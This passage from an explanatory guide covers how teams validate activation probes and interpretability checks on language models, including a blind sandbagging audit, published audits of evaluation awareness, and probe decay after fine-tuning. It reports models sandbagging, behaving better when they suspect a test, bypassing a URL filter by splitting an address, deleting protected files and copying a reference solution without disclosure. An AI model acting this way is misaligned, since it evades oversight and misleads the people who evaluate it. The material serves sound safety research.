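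The comparison isn't quite fair, because Learn-then-Test could skip the hardest runs by returning no threshold. But that is also its main advantage, because it lets a developer know there is a problem before using the check, when they might otherwise get a bad threshold and not find out until later.

The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of cases because it assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration cases and later cases come from the same mix. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-positive target held in 40–86% of certified runs, versus at most 21% for the comparison method. This is encouraging, but 14 runs are too few for precise rates.

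Podolinsky and colleagues also used the base-rate formula to calculate the minimum share of alarms that would be real, which came to 58–71%. These figures depend on how often the robots fail. For example, if a probe catches 70% of failures and has a false-positive rate of 20%, then 70% of its alarms would be real if 40% of attempts failed, but only about 0.3% would be real if one attempt in 1,000 failed.

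### Testing blind, with planted failures

In the steps so far, the team knows which cases are failures, so it can keep adjusting the method until the results look right. In a blind test, someone else prepares the cases, and the team must give its verdict before learning the answers.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the UK's AI Security Institute and reported it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means that a model hides its true capabilities. One group prepared five models. Two of them performed worse than they could on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password or trigger. The other three were harmless, but the group gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second group had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models from their outputs and internal states.

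The second group classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers, Cedar. The group's internal probes had correctly flagged Cedar, with raised deception scores across many tasks, but the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. They concluded that Cedar was the only model they would deploy.

They had some reason for doubt. The double negatives set off the probes on two models, one of which was harmless. Another harmless model looked suspicious because the group had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set. A positive control helped in one case. The group told each model to underperform and checked whether its deception score rose. The other sandbagging model's score didn't rise, so the group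 rightly ignored its probe.

In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its performance so much that they recognised it as a sandbagger. But the same kind of training sometimes improved harmless models too.

The test suggests that a team should decide in advance how much weight to give each method. The investigators might have caught Cedar if they had agreed on a rule for consistently raised deception scores. That is easier to see in hindsight, though, and a rule based on their small comparison set could also have wrongly flagged a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about the methods they tried after the game, which is that success by people who know the answers isn't strong evidence that a method would have worked blind.

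They also warn that ten models, five of them from a trial game, and a single group of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates. Even if a check catches all of five planted failures, the lower 95% confidence limit on its true-positive rate is only 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%. To support a claim of a 95% rate, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. A team can easily plant 59 false claims in individual explanations, but it probably can't build that many separate failing models.

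At the haulage company, someone outside the safety team could prepare several copies of the hiring model. Some would make false claims about CVs in ways the team hasn't seen, and others would be honest but have unusual writing habits. The team would settle on its layer, threshold and decision rule before submitting a verdict on each copy. Planted failures may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the company should describe how it made them.

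### Minimum evidence for three uses

The evidence a team needs depends on what it will do with the result. An alarm that makes someone read an explanation can have a fairly high false-positive rate if the reader has time. A published number needs enough detail for others to judge it, and a release rule has to work without anyone reconsidering each result. The minimums below are a suggestion rather than an established standard:

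| Evidence | Prompting a closer look | Reporting a number | Blocking a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Someone has checked a sample by hand | Two people have labelled a sample independently, and the report gives their rate of agreement | The rate of label errors is well below the false-positive rate the team claims |
| Held-out sources | At least one | Several, with separate results | Several, including the kinds of input expected in use |
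| Surface cues | A check of common words and lengths | Results on new templates and matched harmless cases | The readout passes all the tests for cues the team can identify |
| Text-only baseline | Useful but optional | Results on the same cases | The probe adds something to the baseline, or the rule uses both |
| Threshold | Reviewers can handle the number of alarms | Fixed before the final test, using realistic harmless inputs | Certified for the required error rates, with a limit on false alarms across all the rules |
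| Distribution shift | A list of changes not yet tested | Error rates for each tested change | Acceptable error rates for every change the rule covers |
| Blind test | Not needed | Needed for any claim to find unknown failures | Needed, with both planted failures and harmless models that behave oddly |
| Base rate | A rough estimate of how many alarms will be real | The assumed rate and the resulting share of real alarms | The same calculation for a plausible range of rates |

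## Internal checks in published audits of frontier models

Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state before releasing the model in September 2025, and published the findings in the accompanying report, *System Card* (2025). As far as the company knew, nobody had done this before for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The report gives enough detail to judge which parts of the audit are convincing.

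As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often that it was being tested. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after writing this, so the behavioural tests could make the model look safer than it would be in use. Ignoring the runs in which the model mentions a test would solve this only if it mentioned every test it recognised. In its audit, Anthropic therefore wanted to find out whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, and how it would behave if it didn't recognise them.

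### Features that grew during training

The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of a snapshot (a saved copy) of the model taken during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE still worked on other snapshots. To compare an early snapshot with the final model, they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens in a test set and ranked the features by how much that average had grown.

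Several features connected with fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most on tests of misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or blackmail. One that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of these test sets, third on another and fifth on the fourth. On one set, the synthetic honeypots, they measured only the prompts, so the growth couldn't be a reaction to the model's own remarks about being tested. (A honeypot is a scenario that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave.)

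The rest of the ranking is more mixed and includes features for punctuation in data files and C# code. The top feature on the financial crimes test was for sexual roleplay. Anthropic chose four features after seeing the list, so this part of the audit was exploratory. Some comparison sets helped, since the features barely changed on ordinary training documents, and on random chat questions the largest changes were mostly in features for chat formatting. The search found no features for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception.

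The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, they took the new model's score and added the amount by which it exceeded the old model's. If "test" scored 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, its exaggerated score would be 3. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had some tendency to treat that scenario as a test, but the same result could occur if training had simply made phrases about tests more likely.

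The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good, compared with earlier models, at recognising evaluations when asked. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could already recognise them early in post-training, and that training made it more inclined to think about whether it was being evaluated.

### Suppressing the directions

The researchers tested whether these representations affected behaviour by suppressing 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Four were the features they had picked from the ranking. Six were other features, chosen by methods such as checking which ones were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

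The results on three test sets were:

| Test set | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing most of them either left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%.

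In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's secrets to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Normally it refused to delete the evidence, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This is some evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the model also deleted the files without discussing it, which is unusual for misaligned actions in these scenarios. Anthropic notes that the suppression may just have made the model reason less well.

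The best control was a set of ten random SAE features. Suppressing these reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions in any of the honeypots. That makes it unlikely that just any large enough disturbance would make the model misbehave. The control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the random features matched the length of the other SAE features but not the length of those four directions.

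Anthropic also notes that the worst result was no higher than Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. With only 100 prompts, this comparison is weak evidence. If suppression led to nine misaligned actions, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 16%. However, the worst result was the highest of 14, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. The research sabotage test gives a clearer comparison, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only a few per cent of the time, even under suppression.

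### What weakened the conclusion

The effect was largest on the honeypots, which closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, and absent on the financial crimes test set. So the highest rate from the honeypots can't be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the rate of misaligned actions more in an earlier snapshot, in some cases above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training made the model better behaved in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. That seems reasonable, although later training might also have spread the awareness over more directions, so that suppressing one of them had less effect.

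The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effects that didn't seriously degrade the output. They discarded garbled transcripts with a classifier and used a lower strength for longer conversations. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it measures the size of the effect poorly. Anthropic itself calls for more systematic methods.

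It's also unclear what the directions represent. A direction might mix awareness of tests with ethical caution, so that suppressing it removes both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features mention good or bad conduct. But the feature for "fake or suspicious content" could easily include suspicion of a dishonest request, which would be useful outside tests too. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing this feature mainly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. In one case the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", while writing that this violated the policy.

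Finally, the researchers checked whether the four features from the ranking predicted behaviour without steering. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few other samples remained. They ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times, for 1,000 samples. Among the samples that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, and even less well when the researchers measured them only on the prompts. All ten samples from a honeypot have the same prompt activations, so the prompt-only analysis had only 100 different scores.

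The audit provides decent evidence that something related to recognising tests restrained Sonnet 4.5 in some scenarios, but it doesn't show how much. The suppression experiment came closer to testing an expectation than the feature search did, because it had a clear prediction and a control. However, Anthropic set no threshold for an acceptable rise in misaligned actions and attached no consequence to a rise. A team repeating the work could specify the directions to suppress in advance, set the suppression strength on separate prompts and require, for example, that the rate of misaligned actions be no more than two percentage points above the highest rate from random directions.

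### A more standard procedure

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reuses the tests and general method from the audit of Opus 4.5. The researchers suppressed four directions derived from prompt pairs, all at a single strength, a tenth of the model's average activation length at its middle layer. This was about the highest strength they could use without causing odd outputs. Their control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

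Only the "testing" versus "conversation" direction had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user. The resulting rate was above Opus 4.5's normal rate but below Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the increase came from helping users with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts. Misaligned actions stayed near zero on separate tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

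Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 might be more likely to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, the model might recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would consider this with real users too. A team could start to distinguish these explanations by checking whether the direction is also active when real users make harmful requests.

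The researchers also looked for sandbagging on two sets of biology questions. Suppressing the model's internal directions for evaluation awareness and refusal did not significantly change its scores, so they found no evidence that it was holding back. This check has no positive control. It would be more convincing if the same procedure had restored the score of a model trained to hold back on these questions.

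Another experiment shows a limit of the approach. The researchers used a model trained to describe activations in words to check for silent awareness, where the tested model recognises the blackmail test without saying so. Suppressing the "testing" direction almost eliminated written mentions of a test. It also substantially reduced silent awareness, which still remained fairly common. If that measurement is right, the suppressed model often recognised the test, so we can't infer from its good behaviour what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

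### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's later audits rely heavily on this kind of tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to build one. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One is the verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the other is the reconstructor, which tries to turn that text back into the activation. Training repeats these steps:

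1. Take an activation h from the model under study.
2. Feed it to the verbalizer in place of a word, and have the verbalizer write a description.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

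1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the share is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This process does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. Because the verbalizer first learned to imitate another model's guesses, its fluency is not a sign of accuracy.

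The two models could also have developed a private code, hiding information in odd word choices. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers could measure these errors by comparing the descriptions with the original text. Nobody has an equivalent record of what the model was thinking,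 so the error rate for claims about its thinking is unknown.

An intervention gives some evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

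This changed the rhyme roughly half the time, and some of the new lines were awkward, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6 at all. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes. So the description at the line break contained some of the plan, but evidently not all of it.

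### Do the descriptions track evaluation awareness?

Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't compare the descriptions with what the model believed about being tested, they made three changes that should raise or lower that belief and predicted which way the measurement would move. For each transcript, they generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation.

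The researchers first compared tests with real use. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise level. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that barely exceeds 5% isn't clearly above the noise.

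Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions qualifies also makes false alarms more likely, as does taking a probe's highest score over many tokens.

Opus 4.6 also showed little evaluation awareness in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. This is some evidence against one explanation for the suppression results, that the model treats misuse attempts in general as possible tests.

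For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model towards or away from "testing". The measurement moved in the predicted direction on all six evaluations they tried. This is a useful positive control because it shows that the verbalizer can detect an added testing direction, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer would detect awareness that arises naturally and takes a different form.

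They then had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These tests are among the best in the published audits because the researchers knew which result would count against them. The tests support using the measurement to compare sets of prompts, but not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's writing did. The 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even tokens right next to such a passage showed no sign of awareness.

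The autoencoder also helped find a planted problem. The researchers tested it on a model that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with the autoencoder could identify the problem without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the output of an autoencoder trained at a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, so a team that chose that layer could easily have missed the problem.

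### Watching a model during training

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes something closer to continuous internal monitoring. The researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and found SAE features for them. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deception, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

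The concepts and the threshold make this check more like an assertion than the Sonnet 4.5 feature search was. But the researchers also added features they noticed along the way, and they give no true-positive rate. The check is good enough for prompting a closer look, and it did find real problems. In one case, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model emptied files it was supposed to delete. The training task had a bug, and the model had no tool for deleting files.

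High activation of a feature can be hard to interpret, though. In another transcript, the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the sense that it is bad. If so, high activation could come before either a violation or a refusal, and a check that flags it as misconduct would sometimes flag good behaviour.

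In the same audit, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and less likely to stop and think first. Someone writing assertions in advance would probably have guessed the opposite. This is a good reason to explore before settling on assertions, as long as the team then tests them on new data.

### What counts as one case of awareness

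Anthropic also used a verbalizer to measure evaluation awareness in automated audits of Mythos Preview. The researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then read the activation just before each of the model's turns. They found some form of awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model did not write it down. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and the remaining 83.0% showed no awareness.

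The figure is much higher for whole conversations, because one turn is enough to count. About 29% of the separate conversations, or branches, within these audits showed unwritten awareness (71.3% showed none). A majority of full transcripts, which can contain several branches, showed some, perhaps partly because some end with a debriefing that discusses the evaluation. A rate of 8%, 29% or over 50% could describe the same model in the same audit, so reports need to specify whether they are counting turns, branches or transcripts.

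As a control, the researchers checked about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company and found silent awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. This suggests that false alarms are rare in ordinary work, but Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes, which would look more like the tests.

The researchers also built a probe from prompts that described a test and prompts that didn't. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. They present four transcripts that both methods flagged, and having two independent signs makes those cases more believable. But the weak agreement means at least one of the methods isn't a good measure of awareness, and the 7.6% figure depends entirely on the verbalizer.

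A similar disagreement came up when the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, while no SAE feature did. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. That may be right, but a team could explain away almost any disagreement this way unless it had decided beforehand which method to trust.

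Suppressing each of the three awareness-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The researchers ran these tests on an early version of the model, so the results don't directly describe the final one.

### The argument over Claude Opus 4.8

In June 2026, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 drew a detailed critique of its construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is named after. The objection was that Anthropic sounded more confident than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

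Suppressing directions for evaluation awareness moderately increased cooperation with misuse, deception and important omissions. But suppressing one of the meaningless control directions reduced mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the real ones, so a drop in those mentions can't show that the suppression removed awareness. The changes in behaviour would still be informative if suppressing the control direction didn't produce them.

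The critique also argues that the test scores become less informative either way. If awareness made the model more honest, some of its honesty depended on being watched. If the effect had another cause, the internal method wasn't measuring awareness. The first point seems right. The second is a reason to distrust the internal method, but it isn't evidence that the behavioural scores are wrong.

Claude models did much of the judging, which is another concern. Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts and scored some of the tests of its successor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had checked whether its judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, but that check wouldn't reveal mistakes that both models make. The same concern applies to natural language autoencoders, since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes and another Claude model often grades the descriptions. Outside testers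 also examined Opus 4.8, which helps, but they ran fewer tests.

### Wider coverage, with unclear error rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes much broader monitoring. Anthropic trained probes for concerns it had listed in advance and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training. Anthropic then had a Claude-based investigator apply an autoencoder to the most concerning transcripts and look for conflicts between the model's internal state and its written reasoning.

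In one automated audit, Mythos 5 wasn't allowed to access the internet, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and it then split a web address into pieces so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The verbalizer described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The description is accurate, but the trick was also visible in the command, so the internal evidence adds fairly little here.

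In another case, the model stopped partway through a harmful reply that someone else had started for it. It wrote nothing about a test, but the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly suggested that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says it can't tell whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal.

A probe meant to detect boredom caught one instance of cheating, in which a coding agent found the reference solution in the project's history, copied from it, and presented the result without mentioning this. The find was useful, but it doesn't count as a success for the boredom probe, and it gives little evidence of how many similar cases the probes for cheating would catch.

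These examples come from transcripts that other methods had already flagged, and the investigator was looking for hidden conflicts. To judge how much weight the examples deserve, we'd want the same investigator to also examine randomly chosen ordinary transcripts, without knowing which were flagged. If it reported hidden motives in many of the ordinary ones too, the examples would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic cautions that the descriptions aren't reliable readouts of the model's thoughts.

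The audits have been most convincing when a description led to something people could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer's descriptions suggested the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

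### Why nearly all of this comes from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more of this work than other developers, so the public record is weak evidence of what the others do privately. OpenAI's toxic persona research used deliberately fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. Google's published probes for Gemini detect harmful requests from users, so they monitor how people use the model rather than whether the model is trustworthy. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise tested internal methods blind, but on models prepared for the purpose. All three are useful for designing an audit, but none is a pre-release internal audit of a frontier model like the ones above.

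The company that built the audited models also chose the methods, ran the tests and decided which examples to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the audits without access to the models' activations. But they can examine the main tool, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and working autoencoders for several open models.

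## Acting on results and keeping checks valid

Suppose people read the hiring model's 300 explanations and find no false claims about the CVs, but the haulage company's deception probe flags 14 of the explanations. The assertion allows at most six flags, so the release has to wait while the team finds out whether the readers missed a problem or the probe is wrong.

### When the model behaves well but the check fails

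The team should start by rerunning the controls, which is quick and may explain the alarm. The probe should still flag at least 80 of the 100 explanations that the model wrote when told to misstate the CV, and only about 1% of explanations known to be honest. If it now flags 5% of the honest ones, it would flag about 15 of 300 explanations from a completely honest model, so 14 flags would not be unusual.

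If the controls give the expected results, someone should reread the flagged explanations alongside the CVs. The flagged explanations should be mixed with unflagged ones, without labels, because people who expect to find deception tend to find it. The reader should also look for anything the flagged cases share. For example, ten of the 14 applicants might have a long gap in their employment history.

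The next step is to use an independent readout, built from different examples and preferably with a different method. Suppose the team thought there was a 5% chance that the model had this fault, and the check fails for 80% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. After the first failure, the chance of a fault is 46%. If a second check with the same error rates also fails, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to 93%. If the second check passes, the chance falls to 15%. But a second probe trained on the same examples may repeat the first one's mistakes, in which case a second failure would not make a fault any more likely.

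Finally, the team should build new behavioural tests that target the suspected fault. Suppose one CV in 20 has a long employment gap, and the model misstates the gap in 5% of those cases. A general test of 300 applications would have a 47% chance of producing no misstated gaps, compared with 0.6% for a test of 100 CVs that all have gaps.

If the new tests find false claims, the company has an ordinary behavioural failure to fix. If they find nothing, the alarm is still unexplained, and the team should not raise the threshold just to make the model pass, especially when the rule blocks a release. Evidence that the readout was wrong, such as a failed control, is a good reason to set aside a failed check, and the team should record it. The team should also test any new threshold on new data.

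This procedure works less well for evaluation awareness, because the model may also recognise a more targeted prompt as a test. The team can instead make the prompts more realistic or suppress the relevant direction, as Anthropic did in its audits.

### When the model misbehaves but the check passes

If the model tells an applicant that her CV lists no licence when it does, the explanation is false even if the probe score is low. Once the team has confirmed that the marking is right, it should still count the answer as a behavioural failure and question whether the probe covers such cases.

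The team can measure the probe's coverage by running it on the failures. Suppose people find 20 false claims and the probe flags three of them, a true-positive rate of 15% with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. The team had been counting on at least 80%. These 20 claims may not be typical, because people probably found the most obvious ones, but the team should still review any earlier release that relied on this probe and check whether the other evidence was enough.

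The team should keep some of the 20 failures out of the probe's training data so that it has new failures to test the retrained probe on. It should also repeat the earlier tests on the retrained probe.

Sometimes a check is correct but doesn't test the part of the process that failed. If the licence probe passes but the model rejects licensed drivers, the team can start by looking for the fault in how the model uses the licence information.

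### Why a readout expires

A readout can stop working even when the model stays the same, because inputs can change gradually in use. The refusal feature mentioned earlier (Kissane et al., 2024) did not carry over from chat-formatted text to web text.

Retraining causes a different problem, because it can move the representation a probe reads. In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, licensed applicants produce (2, 0) and unlicensed ones (−2, 0), so a probe that reads the first number separates them perfectly. After fine-tuning, licensed applicants produce (0, 2) and unlicensed ones (0, −2). The old probe now gives everyone a score of zero, even though the information is still there and a new probe that reads the second number would separate them perfectly.

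*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways and tested the probes again, using six layers and five versions of each probe.

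Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

| Update | Probes tested | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC now below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
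| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. The exact percentages are less certain than you might expect from the number of probes, because the merged and unmerged versions contain the same fine-tuning and the five versions of each probe share most of their training data. The table therefore describes only a handful of fine-tuning runs on two fairly small models.

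The kind of probe also mattered. Across all the updates, 57% of the personal-information probes had a big drop, compared with 8% of the probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Fine-tuning a model on refusals left the unsafe-request probes fairly stable, so a team can't assume a probe will fail just because training targeted a related behaviour.

A small fall in AUROC can also hide a larger loss of detection at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the corresponding falls were 0.014 and nearly 12 percentage points. These figures assume that someone resets the threshold after the update to keep false positives at 1%. A team that keeps its old threshold could do worse.

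Most of the information was still there. In 42 cases where Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It works as follows:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one.
2. Fit a map that turns each of the new activations into the matching old one.
3. Apply the map to new activations before giving them to the old probe.

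In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC, which is a generous threshold, but the results were better than that. The repaired harmfulness probes reached an AUROC of 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the method wasn't succeeding by accident.

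If fine-tuning changed what the model represents about some applicants, this repair could partly hide the change, because the map is designed to make the new activations resemble the old ones. The team should fit the map on unrelated prompts and then repeat the controls on the updated model.

Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantization. A team with many probes could use Duan's method for predicting which ones will fail. The method ranked probes better than simple averages from earlier updates did, even for a family of updates missing from its training data. Duan presents it as a way to decide which probes to retest first, and it can't replace retesting.

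### Moving a probe to another model

When a developer replaces a model completely, the old probe may not even fit, because the new activations can have a different length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each activation by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples, called anchors. Both models read the same anchors. For each new text, the method measures the angle between its activation u and each anchor's activation v:

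angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

Suppose two anchors produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and a new text produces (1, 1). The text is at 45° to each anchor. In a second model, the anchors produce (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the text produces (0, 1, 1). The text is again at 45° to each anchor, so a probe that reads angles gets the same input from both models.

Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for most tasks and 600 for safety. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one list before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models.

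They tested trivia and safety on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and mathematics on four models with 4 to 12 billion. In the trivia tests below, the probe predicts the correct answer to a two-option question. In the safety tests, it predicts whether another model will label the reply unsafe. In the mathematics test, it predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be right.

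The last column shows the fraction of the anchored probe's above-chance performance that remained after the move, calculated as (moved AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5).

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Trivia, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
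| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

For the results on moved probes, the researchers picked the source probe that had transferred best to other models, without using labels from the target. They report that moved probes keep at least 85% of their performance above chance on average. That is accurate for each group of tasks, but the average can obscure large differences between models. On TruthfulQA, most of the loss came from Llama 3.2 3B, where every probe from another model did little better than chance, although a probe trained on the model itself worked well.

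Results for models outside the original groups were mixed. Trivia probes transferred well to all three models the researchers tried. But the mathematics probe scored only 0.52–0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. The safety probe trained on BeaverTails scored between 0.575 and 0.792 on the three models. These figures are very noisy because only 1.0–4.8% of the models' replies were unsafe, which would be about two to ten in a test set of 200.

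Transfer was harder when the data changed as well as the model. When the researchers moved a safety probe to a new model and from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, its AUROC was 0.651.

Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning. The researchers tested this on the same unsafe requests and safe lookalikes that Duan had used for the most stable probes. A test of anchoring on personal information, where Duan's probes failed most often, would be more useful.

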